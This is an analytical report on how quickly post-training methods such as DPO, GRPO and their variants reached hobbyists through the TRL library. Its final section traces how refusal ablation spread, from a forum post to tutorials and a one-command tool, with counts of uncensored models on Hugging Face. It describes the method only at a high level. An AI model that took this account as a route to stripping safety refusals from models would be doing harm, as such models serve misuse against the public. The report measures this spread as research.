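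Tutorials followed within the month. Hugging Face showed how to use DPO on Llama 2, which Meta had released in July. *RLHF and alternatives* (2023), from Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling tools, explained the method to readers who did not know RLHF. By the end of August, a hobbyist could get library code, instructions and a good base model for free.

The first DPO model to attract wide attention came from Hugging Face itself. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a new open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, on about 200,000 dialogues generated by GPT-3.5, then ran DPO on a dataset called UltraFeedback. They evaluated the result mainly with two tests judged by GPT-4. On MT-Bench, which scores answers from 1 to 10, Zephyr scored 7.34 and Meta's Llama 2 chat model, ten times as large, scored 6.86. On AlpacaEval, which counts how often GPT-4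 prefers a model's answer to one from text-davinci-003, the larger model was slightly ahead, by 92.7% to 90.6%. Zephyr was much weaker than the best commercial models in mathematics and coding.

Most training runs for Zephyr took two to four hours on 16 professional graphics cards, or 32 to 64 hours of card time, and nobody had to label any data by hand. Tunstall and colleagues published the model, the code, the processed datasets and instructions.

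A month later, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington trained Tülu 2, a family of models based on Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. *Camels in a Changing Climate* describes how they copied Zephyr's DPO data and settings and were surprised that these worked at every size. Lambert, who took part, writes that their first run at 70 billion parameters succeeded, something he had never seen in his career.

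| Tülu 2 model | AlpacaEval, before and after DPO | MT-Bench, before and after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 73.9% → 85.1% | 6.30 → 6.27 |
| 13 billion | 78.9% → 89.5% | 6.70 → 7.00 |
| 70 billion | 86.6% → 95.1% | 7.49 → 7.89 |

DPO also lowered the 70-billion-parameter model's score on a multilingual question-answering test from 53.6 to 35.8. Ivison and colleagues attribute the drop to training data that was mostly in English.

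### Why working code did not produce good models sooner

Low awareness can't explain much of the delay. Lambert writes in his newsletter that researchers had been debating DPO since June and asking when somebody would use it in a large model. A lack of skill or equipment is also a poor explanation. Rasul and several other TRL developers co-wrote the Zephyr paper. They had the code, a large cluster of graphics cards and the advice of DPO's inventors, but Zephyr still appeared up to 84 days after the library release. They may have been busy with other work for part of that time.

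Lambert says people took until about autumn 2023 to find the right data and settings. He stresses the learning rate, which was 0.0000005 for Zephyr and Tülu 2. He gives 0.0003, 600 times higher, as the usual default in machine learning and says Zephyr's value was low enough to confuse many practitioners. Ivison and colleagues call the low rate "required for stable and effective DPO training".

A factor of 600 probably exaggerates how far wrong people were, because they had better starting points than a general default.

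| Where the learning rate comes from | Value | Multiple of Zephyr's DPO rate |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr and Tülu 2, DPO | 0.0000005 | 1 |
| DPO paper, default | 0.000001 | 2 |
| Zephyr, supervised fine-tuning | 0.00002 | 40 |
| Hugging Face's general default for training | 0.00005 | 100 |
| Common default, according to Lambert | 0.0003 | 600 |

The DPO paper recommends a learning rate only twice as high as Zephyr's. That figure is from the July 2024 version, but if the first version had the same one, anyone who followed the paper closely would have started near the right value. The two rates aren't exactly comparable, since Rafailov and colleagues used a different optimizer and a batch size of 64, while Tunstall and colleagues used a batch size of 32. Both teams used a β of 0.1.

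The low learning rate could still have been an obstacle for people who did not read the paper's appendix. TRL's DPO trainer now sets the rate to 0.000001, overriding the general default of 0.00005. If the August 2023 version lacked this override, users who accepted the default were training at 100 times Zephyr's rate. Lambert also reports that for months people had mostly tried to carry over recipes from PPO, so they may have been copying settings unsuited to DPO.

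The other half of Lambert's explanation is data. In the DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues trained models of up to 6 billion parameters to write positive film reviews, summarise Reddit posts and hold short conversations. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries above human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. These were good results for a research paper, but none of the models was a general assistant that hobbyists would want to download.

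UltraFeedback was broader, with about 64,000 prompts, each answered by four different models. GPT-4 rated every answer for qualities such as honesty, helpfulness and following instructions. Tunstall and colleagues took the answer with the highest average rating as the chosen one. They picked the rejected one at random from the other three, rather than always using the worst, to add variety and make the task harder. Lambert calls UltraFeedback the first prominent open preference dataset with machine-made ratings, and suspects that something about it suits DPO.

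The timing fits this explanation. The UltraFeedback paper dates from October 2023, and Zephyr followed within 24 days. As with LoRA, most of the delay came before the last necessary component was available, and someone used that component almost immediately.

Some experimental evidence also suggests that the pairs in UltraFeedback were useful. After supervised fine-tuning on dialogues alone, Mistral 7B scored 6.64 on MT-Bench. Further supervised training on UltraFeedback's best answers lowered the score to 6.19, while one pass of DPO over the same dataset instead raised it to 7.00. The gain apparently came from comparing good answers with worse ones, since training on the good ones alone didn't help. On AlpacaEval, however, DPO's gain was only 0.4 percentage points, well within the margin of error.

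Mistral 7B also came out that autumn, which complicates the story. Mistral's own chat version scored 6.84 on MT-Bench without DPO, practically the same as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Much of the result that made Zephyr famous therefore came from its base model. The 7-billion-parameter Tülu 2 used the same DPO data and nearly the same settings as Zephyr but a Llama 2 base, and it scored 6.27, more than a point lower than Zephyr. The two models also differed in their supervised fine-tuning, so the base may not account for the whole gap.

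DPO worked without Mistral, since it improved the larger Tülu 2 models on both tests. But a hobbyist who had found Zephyr's settings and data in August would have had only Llama 2 to use them on, and might have made a decent small model that few people noticed. The most likely explanation is that good data and settings made DPO work reliably, and that using Mistral as the base made a small DPO model good enough to attract attention.

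The tests may also overstate the quality of the autumn models. GPT-4 rated the answers in UltraFeedback and also judged MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, so training on its ratings could teach a model to match GPT-4's particular preferences. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 favours long answers and models trained on its own output. Lambert calls the overlap a possible form of contamination, meaning that information about the test has leaked into the training data.

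### What would test Lambert's explanation

Lambert was well placed to know what went wrong that summer, since he is an author of the Zephyr and Tülu 2 papers and is credited as an author of TRL. But he is one participant, and his account gives a decisive role to a recipe that his own colleagues found. The ablations in the Zephyr paper vary the stages of training and the number of passes through the data, but not the learning rate.

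Researchers could test directly and inexpensively whether settings or data were the main obstacle. They could run DPO on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with two datasets, UltraFeedback and the human-labelled dialogues that Rafailov and colleagues used, at each of the five learning rates in the table above. If each run took as long as Zephyr's, the ten runs would take 320 to 640 hours of card time. The main obstacle was settings if the older data worked well at the low rate, or data if only UltraFeedback worked. Humans, or a judge other than GPT-4, would have to assess the results to avoid the overlap between training and testing.

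Later work covers parts of this. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) starts from the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2, varies the preference data, algorithm, reward model and prompts, and measures the results on 11 benchmarks. This design can show how much the data matters once the settings are good, but not how many people had bad settings in 2023. *Tulu 3* (2024) compares learning rates for DPO at 70 billion parameters, but its researchers also already knew roughly which values to try.

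UltraFeedback has also held up well. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compares preference datasets on six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Among the original datasets, the newer TuluDPO performed best and UltraFeedback came second. A selected mixture of examples beat both. This makes it more plausible that UltraFeedback was unusually good for 2023, but explaining the delay requires comparing it with the data people were using that August.

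Many uploaded models include their training settings, so somebody could also collect the DPO models uploaded between August and October 2023 and check their learning rates and datasets. A large number of poor models trained at high rates would support Lambert's explanation. If hardly anyone had uploaded a DPO model, the problem was more likely a lack of interest or doubts about the method. Lambert writes that many experts he spoke to did have doubts. They saw a fundamental limit in DPO's mathematics, because it never learns a separate reward model that could judge new kinds of answers.

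### Available in August, usable later

Working code for a method can be available before there is well-known proof that someone without special knowledge can run it and expect a good result. TRL's users could get DPO code after 65 days, but the first such proof was Zephyr, up to 84 days later.

Tülu 2's success is stronger evidence than Zephyr's that DPO was usable. The Zephyr team had searched for good settings. Ivison and colleagues reused those settings with a different base model and different supervised data, and still got a good model. They also used a version of DPO written for Google's chips instead of TRL's. Software was evidently no longer the bottleneck, and one group could use another's recipe.

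LoRA's first users had the opposite problem, a learning rate that was too low. In both cases, a beginner with a bad model couldn't easily tell whether the method, the data or the learning rate was to blame.

Even in November 2023, it was unclear whether hobbyists could use DPO at home. Tunstall and colleagues trained all of Zephyr's weights on professional cards. They expected LoRA to give similar results but hadn't tried it. Ivison and colleagues tried QLoRA for supervised fine-tuning, but their 7-billion-parameter model scored 56.1% on AlpacaEval, compared with 73.9% after full fine-tuning, so they didn't use QLoRA for DPO. A hobbyist with a single consumer card had the data and settings by then, but still had to find out whether they worked with a LoRA adapter.

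The library date better indicates when a determined expert could have applied DPO, though experts might have been able to do so even earlier, since the inventors' code came first. Wide use among hobbyists began at least a few months after the library date.

The two well-known models shared a DPO recipe but also differed greatly in their safeguards. Tunstall and colleagues aimed only for helpfulness with Zephyr and left safety to future work. On ToxiGen, a test that tries to provoke hateful text about particular groups, Zephyr's output was toxic 64% of the time, compared with 0.5% for the Tülu 2 model of the same size. The difference must come mostly from the base models and the earlier fine-tuning. A training method's popularity is therefore a poor guide to the safety of the resulting models.

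### DPO in 2026

DPO is now easy to run. Hugging Face's opening example loads a small Qwen model and the UltraFeedback dataset and starts training in a few lines of code. The defaults are a β of 0.1, a learning rate of 0.000001 and three passes through the data, all close or identical to Zephyr's, so a newcomer can start without knowing that the learning rate was once a problem.

The hardware requirement is also lower. DPO's reference copy can roughly double the memory needed for weights, but TRL can compute the reference model's probabilities once before training, then remove the copy from memory. TRL can also train a LoRA adapter with one extra option, and the suggested learning rate for this in the documentation is higher, at about 0.00001. On the rented service Tinker, a single command starts a run. The example in Thinking Machines' *dpo guide* uses the same learning rate, 0.00001, and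 the same β, 0.1.

Hobbyists could use DPO before companies adopted it. In late 2023, Lambert had not heard of any paid service whose model was trained with DPO, and knew of at least one company that had tried it and given up. Phan's *Post fine-tuning LLMs with Direct Preference Optimization* lists Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B and Meta's Llama 3, released in spring 2024, as models that used the method. Researchers have since proposed many variants, and TRL's trainer offers more than a dozen versions of the loss.

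Developers of open models still use DPO, usually as one stage among several. *Tulu 3* put it between supervised fine-tuning and a final round of reinforcement learning. According to Lambert, the makers of Olmo 3, SmolLM 3, Nemotron 3 and LFM2, all from the second half of 2025, used DPO or something close to it. He thinks that DPO produces a solid model but not the best one, and that most laboratories have enough engineers to run methods that can produce better models. Hobbyists rarely have that choice, so DPO's simplicity matters more to them.

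## Do newer methods arrive faster, and which never arrive?

Newer post-training methods have not clearly reached hobbyists' software faster than older ones. The training library TRL often added methods about two months after their preprints, in both 2023 and 2026, but others took a year or more. These figures exclude methods that TRL never added, so they make research seem to spread faster than it does.

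Library support is the easiest milestone to compare because every TRL release has a date. The dates below come from the version history in von Werra's *trl 1.0.0* (2026).

| Method | Preprint | First TRL release | Lag in days | Did the paper's authors write the library code? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GKD | 23 June 2023 | 19 September 2024 | 454 | Unclear |
| NEFTune | 9 October 2023 | 8 November 2023 | 30 | No |
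| IPO | 18 October 2023 | 22 December 2023 | 65 | No |
| KTO | 2 February 2024 | 22 December 2023 | −42 | No, but the first author later fixed bugs |
| GRPO | 5 February 2024 | 29 January 2025 | 359 | No |
| Online DPO | 7 February 2024 | 29 August 2024 | 204 | No |
| RLOO | 22 February 2024 | 5 June 2024 | 104 | Unclear |
| ORPO | 12 March 2024 | 11 April 2024 | 30 | Unclear |
| SimPO | 23 May 2024 | 30 March 2026 at the latest | 676 at most | Unclear |
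| APO | 12 August 2024 | 29 August 2024 | 17 | Apparently |
| Dr. GRPO | 26 March 2025 | 22 March 2025 | −4 | No |
| SDFT | Late January 2026 | 30 March 2026 | About 60 | No |
| SDPO | Late January 2026 | 30 March 2026 | About 60 | No, but one of them advised |

Two of the lags are negative because the methods were described publicly before their preprints appeared. TRL's maintainers added KTO six weeks before its preprint, so they must have had some earlier account of it. The table gives only an upper limit for SimPO's lag, based on Hugging Face's list of methods in TRL 1.0. SimPO probably arrived much sooner, and the comparisons below leave it out.

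A few maintainers wrote most of the library code. Kashif Rasul, who had added DPO, also added IPO and KTO, and Quentin Gallouédec added GRPO and Dr. GRPO. APO is the only method that its own authors probably added. Hugging Face credits the APO code to an account whose name suggests a link to Contextual AI, the company the method came from. APO took only 17 days to arrive, but NEFTune took 30 without its authors' help, and one case can't show how much authors' involvement matters.

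### DPO's variants

Several of these methods are variants of DPO. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers grows, so training can push the answers apart without limit. IPO (identity preference optimisation) sets a target for the gap instead. Its loss is

(gap − 1/(2β))²

With β at 0.1, the target gap is 5, so gaps of 2 and 8 are penalized equally. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the reason for the change is that DPO's formula can make a model overfit, or learn its training examples too closely.

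KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) does not need pairs. Each example is a single answer with a label, good or bad, such as a user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer* gives the loss for a good answer as

w × [1 − σ(β × (log-ratio − KL))]

For a bad answer, the log-ratio and KL swap places. KL estimates how far the model has drifted overall from its starting point, and w is a weight that corrects for an imbalance between good and bad examples. If β is 0.1 and KL and w are both 1, a good answer with a log-ratio of 1 has a loss of 0.5. Raising the log-ratio to 3 reduces the loss to about 0.45.

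KTO's data is easier to collect than DPO's, but its trainer must process at least two examples at once because it estimates KL by matching prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch. Hugging Face recommends at least four, which can be difficult for hobbyists whose graphics cards have little memory.

ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) and SimPO (simple preference optimisation) remove DPO's frozen reference model, which saves memory. ORPO adds a penalty for rejected answers to ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so one training run replaces two. SimPO scores an answer by its average log-probability per token and trains the model to score the chosen answer above the rejected one by a fixed margin.

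APO (anchored preference optimisation) offers two losses, and the user picks one according to how good the model already is. The first makes chosen answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. The second, for a model whose answers are already better than those in the dataset, makes both less likely but reduces the probability of the rejected ones more. In Online DPO, from Google DeepMind, the model generates two new answers to each prompt during training and a reward model picks the better one.

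Two of the other methods in the table don't involve preferences. During supervised fine-tuning, NEFTune adds random noise to the numbers that represent each token. GKD (generalised knowledge distillation) trains a small model on its own answers, with feedback from a larger model as the small one generates them.

Rasul could add IPO and KTO as new options in the existing DPO trainer. Online DPO, which took 204 days to arrive, also needed code to generate and score answers during training. The extra code may explain part of the difference in lag, but lags vary a lot even among methods for ordinary fine-tuning, such as NEFTune and GKD.

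The first version in a library may also be wrong. TRL added IPO in December 2023, and Hugging Face's release notes of 16 February 2024, *DPO important fixes*, report a correction to the IPO loss that led to consistent results. A user who needed a correct version waited 121 days from the preprint, almost twice the 65 days in the table. KTO got its own trainer in March 2024, and Hugging Face's *New Trainer* credits several bug fixes in that release to Kawin Ethayarajh, the KTO paper's first author.

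### GRPO: a year after the paper, nine days after R1

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning method from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. *DeepSeekMath*, the February 2024 paper that introduced it, reported strong gains in mathematics. TRL didn't have a GRPO trainer until almost a year later.

For each question, the model writes a group of answers, often 16, and a reward function scores them. In mathematics or programming this can be a simple program that checks the final result or runs some tests, so nobody needs to train a reward model. PPO, the older method, also trains a "value model" to predict how much reward to expect, because a right answer to a hard question should count for more than one to an easy question. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves the memory that the value model would take up. Each answer gets an "advantage", A:

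A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If 8 of 16 answers are right and a right answer earns 1 point, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Each right answer then has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. GRPO therefore works only on questions the model can already solve some of the time.

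Training makes every token in a good answer more likely and every token in a bad one less likely. For each token, let w be its probability under the current model divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. As Hugging Face's *Paper Index* explains, GRPO calculates w separately for each token, but all the tokens in an answer share the same A. Training tries to increase the average of

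min(w × A, clip(w) × A)

Here clip(w) keeps w between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, making a token in a good answer more than 1.2 times as likely as before doesn't increase the objective any further, which limits how much one batch can change the model. The objective usually also includes a small penalty for drifting from a reference model, as in DPO.

Dr. GRPO, a variant from March 2025, removes GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If 15 of 16 answers are right, the standard deviation is about 0.24, and the division gives the one wrong answer an advantage of about −3.9. In an evenly split group, a wrong answer has an advantage of −1. Without the division, the two values are −0.94 and −0.5, so very easy or very hard questions have less influence on training.

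DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons at length before it answers, on 20 January 2025. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, and DeepSeek had trained it with GRPO. On 28 January, Hugging Face announced Open-R1, a project to reproduce R1 openly, and the next day it released the version of TRL with a GRPO trainer. The trainer came out 359 days after the GRPO paper but only 9 days after R1. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* credits the work to Gallouédec, who may have started before R1 came out, in which case the work took longer than 9 days.

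Programming difficulty can't explain most of the year's delay. TRL had supported Cohere's RLOO ("REINFORCE leave-one-out") since June 2024. Like GRPO, RLOO samples several answers to a prompt, and it judges each one against the average of the others. The two methods are so similar that, as Hugging Face notes, large parts of their trainers are now almost identical line for line. The maintainers could probably have added GRPO that summer if they or their users had wanted it.

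R1 seems a more likely cause of the trainer's arrival in January than the improvement in small open models. The trainer arrived in the week after R1, which gave people a famous result to reproduce. Small open models had become better at mathematics during 2024, notably with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 in September, and this made GRPO more useful to hobbyists because a model has to solve some of the questions before it can improve. But Qwen2.5 had already been available for four months by January. Hobbyists' use of LoRA also took off only after a popular model came out.

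After that, GRPO spread quickly to cheap hardware. To train R1, DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time, each up to 32,768 tokens long, which is far beyond a home computer. But by February 2025, Unsloth (2025) could run GRPO on a 14-billion-parameter model using a free cloud graphics card with 15 gigabytes of memory. According to the release notes, LoRA and QLoRA "actually work for GRPO now". A hobbyist could therefore use GRPO without buying any equipment within 39 days of R1's release.

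A published idea may go unused for 359 days, but once a method becomes famous, the remaining delay may be only 9 or 39 days.

### Counting the methods that never arrived

Lags measured from release notes cover only the methods that a library added. Suppose researchers publish nine methods. Five reach a library after 1, 2, 2, 4 and 6 months, and the other four are still absent after 12. The median lag is 2 months for the five that arrived, but 6 months for all nine, because the fifth-fastest method took 6 months and the missing four must all be slower. The average for all nine can't be calculated because four of the lags are unknown. If one more method had failed to arrive, we would know only that the median for all nine exceeded 12 months.

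KTO, GRPO, Online DPO and RLOO all have preprints from February 2024. By the end of that year, TRL had all of them except GRPO, with a median lag of 104 days. Including GRPO, which arrived later, raises the median to 154 days, so a calculation made at the end of 2024 would have understated the lag by 50 days.

The same problem can create a false trend. By December 2026, a method from January 2026 has had less than 11 months to reach a library. If it takes 15 months, as GKD did, it can't appear in the table yet. Recent years will therefore look fast even if methods aren't arriving any sooner than before.

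To count fairly, a researcher could list every post-training method published in a given month, follow each one for a year and report what share had reached a library by then. In the invented example, that share is five in nine, or 56%. The table can't give this share because it was built mostly from methods that TRL is known to have added.

Sometimes part of a method never arrives even though the rest does. DAPO, a modified form of GRPO, appeared on 18 March 2025, and TRL added one of its changes four days later. Hugging Face now lists five components of DAPO, and TRL supports four of them. The missing one, dynamic sampling, replaces questions on which the answers are all right or all wrong. It changes how the program collects its data, while the other four mostly change the loss, the reward or which answers count. That may be why it is still missing more than a year later, though the maintainers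 could also have decided that few users needed it.

Whether a method has arrived also depends on the library. In Hugging Face's March 2026 comparison, TRL supported DPO, KTO, ORPO, SimPO, IPO and others, while LLaMA-Factory supported DPO, KTO and ORPO. OpenRLHF and torchtune supported only DPO among preference methods, and veRL supported none. Because TRL covers so many methods, its dates probably make methods appear to arrive earlier and more often than almost any other library's dates would.

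### What happens after a method arrives

Hugging Face released TRL 1.0 at the end of March 2026, with more than 75 post-training methods. Most of them are in the library's experimental part, where the maintainers may change or remove anything without notice. The much smaller stable part covers supervised fine-tuning, DPO, reward modelling, RLOO, GRPO and their close variants. It does not include PPO, although TRL began as a library for it.

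Hugging Face decides whether to promote a method by comparing how much people use it with how much work it takes to maintain. A less popular method can still qualify if its code is nearly the same as another trainer's, because the maintainers can then update both together. This favours small variations on methods already in the library.

KTO moved out of the stable part of TRL and later returned. It was an option in the DPO trainer in December 2023 and had its own trainer by March 2024. With version 1.0, the maintainers moved that trainer to the experimental part. Returning it to the stable part was a high priority, according to a warning in an older copy of Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*. By August 2026 the maintainers had rewritten it to match the other trainers and made it stable again. A trainer for knowledge distillation, which teaches one model to imitate another, has since become stable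 too, according to Hugging Face's *TRL* page on PyPI.

Other methods have only lost status. Hugging Face presented Exploratory Preference Optimization, from researchers at Microsoft, MIT and Wisconsin, as a highlight of its September 2024 release. Hugging Face's *Releases* records that the maintainers moved it to the experimental part 15 months later. ORPO arrived within a month of its preprint, but it was also experimental by version 1.0. How fast a method arrives is evidently a poor guide to how long it will remain in use.

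Even well-made software can go unused. TRL's maintainers built a common system of "judges", programs that compare models' answers, but Hugging Face says it was "never really used". The library still includes it, so someone measuring adoption by counting features would see it as a success.

TRL's 3 million monthly downloads can't show which methods people use, because each download includes all of the library's methods. Downloads are also a doubtful way to compare libraries. In March 2026, TRL had 117 times as many monthly PyPI downloads as LLaMA-Factory, but only about a quarter as many GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like.

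Tags on uploaded models would be more informative. Since December 2023, TRL has tagged models with the type of trainer that produced them when users upload them to the Hugging Face Hub, according to Hugging Face's *IPO & KTO & cDPO loss, DPOTrainer enhancements, automatic tags for xxxTrainer*. A researcher could count the tags for KTO, ORPO and DPO each month to see which methods people kept using. The count would miss private models and those made with other software, and it would be hard to separate DPO from variants such as IPO, which use the same trainer.

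### Do coding agents shorten the wait?

Coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct programs with little supervision, could in principle turn a paper into working code faster. But the best-documented recent case suggests that this step was not the main source of delay.

SDPO (self-distillation policy optimisation) uses one model as both teacher and student. The teacher receives feedback on an earlier attempt, such as an error message, and the student learns to make the same predictions without that feedback. SDFT (self-distillation fine-tuning) is similar but learns from a fixed set of examples. On 30 January 2026, within days of the SDPO preprint, an outside contributor proposed adding SDPO to TRL. The proposal, MengAiDev's *Add SDPO (Self-Distillation Policy Optimization) trainer* (2026), included a trainer, tests and an example program.

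The maintainers accepted it 52 days later, after 85 rounds of changes, and released it the following week. They spent some of that time deciding whether SDPO and SDFT should share code and how much to reuse from the GRPO trainer. They also had to finish the code that calculates the teacher's predictions. Drafting the first version therefore took at most a few days of the roughly 60-day lag. An agent that wrote the draft instantly would have saved very little time unless it also shortened the review.

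Agents took part in the review, with mixed results. OpenAI's Codex pointed out a missing check, without which an evaluation could have crashed or mixed up answers to different prompts. Bugbot, from the coding company Cursor, found some real gaps, including settings that had no effect. But it also posted two high-severity warnings in which it concluded that the code was correct. After the maintainers accepted the code, a user noticed that one default for SDFT differed from the original researchers' version.

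Hobbyists were waiting for the result. One participant in the discussion, who had written his own version of SDFT, described himself as "GPU poor" and wanted a form of the trainer that people with little hardware could try. SDFT's inventors built their code on TRL, according to Thinking Machines' *Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT)*, so adding it to the library should have been easier than starting from equations. Thinking Machines has also published a version for its rented training service.

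Agents may be more useful to hobbyists after a method has reached a library. Hugging Face's *Codex is Open Sourcing AI models* describes an extension that lets a user ask a coding agent, in one sentence, to fine-tune a named model on a named dataset. The agent checks the data, picks a rented graphics card, estimates the cost, starts the training and helps with errors. The extension covers supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. Someone with such an agent needs a tutorial much less, although the agent can still choose bad settings.

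Researchers have begun to test these abilities separately. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gives coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex ten hours on one professional graphics card to post-train a base model. This measures whether an agent can choose and run a suitable method, which is close to what a hobbyist would want from it. It is a weaker test of whether an agent can program a new method from a paper.

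The researcher Colin Raffel discusses a paper with a more direct test, in which an agent tries to rebuild training methods from shorter and shorter summaries (Raffel, 2026, in his newsletter *Updates, August 2026*). Raffel has long suspected that the ideas that last are simple, effective and easy to program. If agents can reliably program complicated methods too, ease of programming should have less effect on which methods spread.

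Agents could also make library release dates a less useful measure of when hobbyists start using a method. A hobbyist whose agent can turn a paper into a working program doesn't have to wait for TRL to add the method. The method would then be in use before any release included it, so the lags in the table would be too long. The maintainers' review would still matter to people who want code that someone has checked.

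### No clear trend

The table does not show that newer methods arrive faster. With DPO's 65 days included, the median lag is 65 days for methods preprinted in 2023, 67 days for those from 2024 and about 60 days for those from 2025 and 2026. The groups contain four, six and three methods, so adding one or two more could change any of these medians considerably. The 2025 and 2026 group is also the most likely to be missing slow methods.

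The differences within each year are much larger. Lags for 2023 range from 30 to 454 days, and the two methods from 2026 took about as long as DPO and IPO did in 2023. The fastest arrivals were mostly small changes to trainers that TRL already had. As the library grows, more new methods may be small changes like these, which could arrive faster even if unfamiliar methods take as long as ever. To test this, a researcher would have to sort each year's new methods by how much code they required before looking at their lags.

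## How fast did refusal removal spread?

Hobbyists had written instructions for refusal ablation 47 days after its first public description, four days before the preprint came out. An automated tool appeared after about 18 months. People then published new altered models almost four times as fast as before, though the tool may not account for the whole increase. Applications that use altered models had begun to multiply some months before the tool appeared.

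### Instructions came before the preprint

Refusal ablation needs no training run because it edits a model's weights directly. The first public description was *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024), a preview of a coming paper posted on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers.

| Date | Milestone | Days since forum post | Days since preprint |
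|---|---|---|---|
| 27 April 2024 | Forum post | 0 | −51 |
| 13 June 2024 | First widely read tutorial | 47 | −4 |
| 17 June 2024 | Preprint | 51 | 0 |
| November 2025 | Automated tool | 553 to 582 | 502 to 531 |

The tutorial came out before the preprint, so its author can't have learned the method there, and the forum post is a fairer starting point for measuring the lag. KTO also had a negative lag when measured from its preprint, because it reached the TRL library 42 days earlier. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) did not appear at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, until December. Anyone who watched only conference papers for new ways to remove safeguards would have learned of the method about six months after hobbyists did.

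Refusal ablation faced neither of the obstacles that probably delayed LoRA and DPO. Hobbyists did not have to wait for a suitable model, because popular open-weight chat models that refused requests already existed. Arditi and colleagues got the same result on 13 of them, the largest with 72 billion parameters. The method also required no training run, so hobbyists could not get the learning rate wrong.

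People also wanted models without safeguards before refusal ablation existed as a public method. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, a study of how criminals use such models, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) counted 42 new ones on the Hugging Face Hub in April 2023 and 872 in March 2025. The first year of that growth came before anyone had publicly described refusal ablation. Fine-tuning was the main alternative, and LoRA made it cheap. Of the 562 trained or fine-tuned models whose makers stated their method, 358 used LoRA, 134 used QLoRA and only 39 involved training all the weights. By July 2025, Lin and colleagues had found 1,620 models trained or fine-tuned to work without safeguards, about three times the 548 they attributed to refusal ablation.

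The new method for removing refusals spread quickly among people who were already altering models in a slower way. Its 47-day lag is therefore a poor guide to how fast a method would spread without existing demand.

### How 10a Labs counted altered models

*Uncensored Open-weight Models*, which the AI security company 10a Labs published in September 2026, has the most detailed count. It covers repositories added to the Hub between January 2024 and early March 2026. 10a Labs searched for 55 keywords, including some in Chinese and Japanese, and added everything that 15 prolific producers had published. This produced 17,727 candidate repositories, which OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted.

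| Group | Repositories | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Original altered models | 3,471 | 19.6% |
| Repackaged copies | 8,164 | 46.1% |
| Merges of several models | 547 | 3.1% |
| Datasets for removing safeguards | 178 | 1.0% |
| False matches | 5,367 | 30.3% |

An "original" here is a model whose safety behavior somebody deliberately weakened by refusal ablation, fine-tuning or another method, so many of the 3,471 originals were made without refusal ablation. Each original has an average of 2.4 repackaged copies, and about half of the copies come from three accounts. Hobbyists tend to alter small models, and 41% of the repositories contain models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

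10a Labs did not check GPT-5's sorting against human judgements, so nobody knows how many of the 3,471 belong in the count. Sorting 400 randomly chosen candidates by hand would show the overall error rate to within about five percentage points. A constant error rate would distort the totals but leave the growth figures roughly right, while one that changed over time would distort both.

The count also covers only one hosting site for models, leaving out private copies and models on other sites, including Chinese ones. Some of the models on other sites would be duplicates, since Lin and colleagues found that a third of the models they had identified on the Hub had also spread beyond it.

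### How much did automation add?

Before November 2025, people needed programming skills and some knowledge of how language models work inside to alter one. The automated tool reduced the work to a single command. 10a Labs found no originals made with it in October and 132 in November, which was 55.5% of that month's total.

| | 22 months before the tool | 4.5 months after |
|---|---|---|
| New originals per month | About 89 | About 338 |
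| Producers so far, at the end of the period | About 640 | Over 1,055 |
| New producers per month | About 29 | About 92 |

The last row follows from the one above it. The number of producers is a running total, so the rise from 640 to 1,055 doesn't mean that 1,055 people were active in early 2026. Dividing the number of new producers in each period by the period's length gives a better comparison, and shows that they arrived about three times as fast as before.

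The rise from 89 to 338 originals a month probably overstates the tool's effect. The 89 is an average over 22 months, so if output was growing during that time, the rate just before November was higher. The November figures also suggest a higher rate. If the 132 originals made with the tool were 55.5% of the total, there were about 238 altogether, and people made about 106 without it. The later rate is 3.2 times 106, compared with 3.8 times 89.

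The tool's share of the output also explains only part of the increase. In the first quarter of 2026, it accounted for 54% of new originals. If that share held for the whole 4.5 months, people made about 183 originals a month with the tool and about 155 with other methods. The 155 alone would be 74% more than the earlier average. Some of the 155 may also have been made with the tool, because makers gave no indication of how they altered 21% of all the originals, and for another 17% they mentioned refusal ablation but no particular tool.

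New base models could explain some of the rest. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) tracked altered models on the Hub until September 2025 and found that their number tended to jump after developers released major open-weight models. Growth seemed to slow in the last months of his data, which he thought was consistent with fewer notable releases. This slowdown makes the tool's effect more plausible, since output accelerated again when the tool appeared. But the timing would look the same if several popular models had come out that winter. Counting the altered versions of each new base model before and after November 2025 would help separate the two causes.

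Automation seems to have encouraged people to keep producing altered models as well as to start. About 49% of the tool's users published only one altered model, compared with 69% to 75% of people who used fine-tuning. The tool's users averaged 4.6 models each, while people who fine-tuned models on data without refusals averaged 2.1, even though the tool's users had less than five months to produce theirs. One producer used the tool on models from 72 families in 79 days. But early users of a tool are often its keenest, so the average may fall as more casual users arrive.

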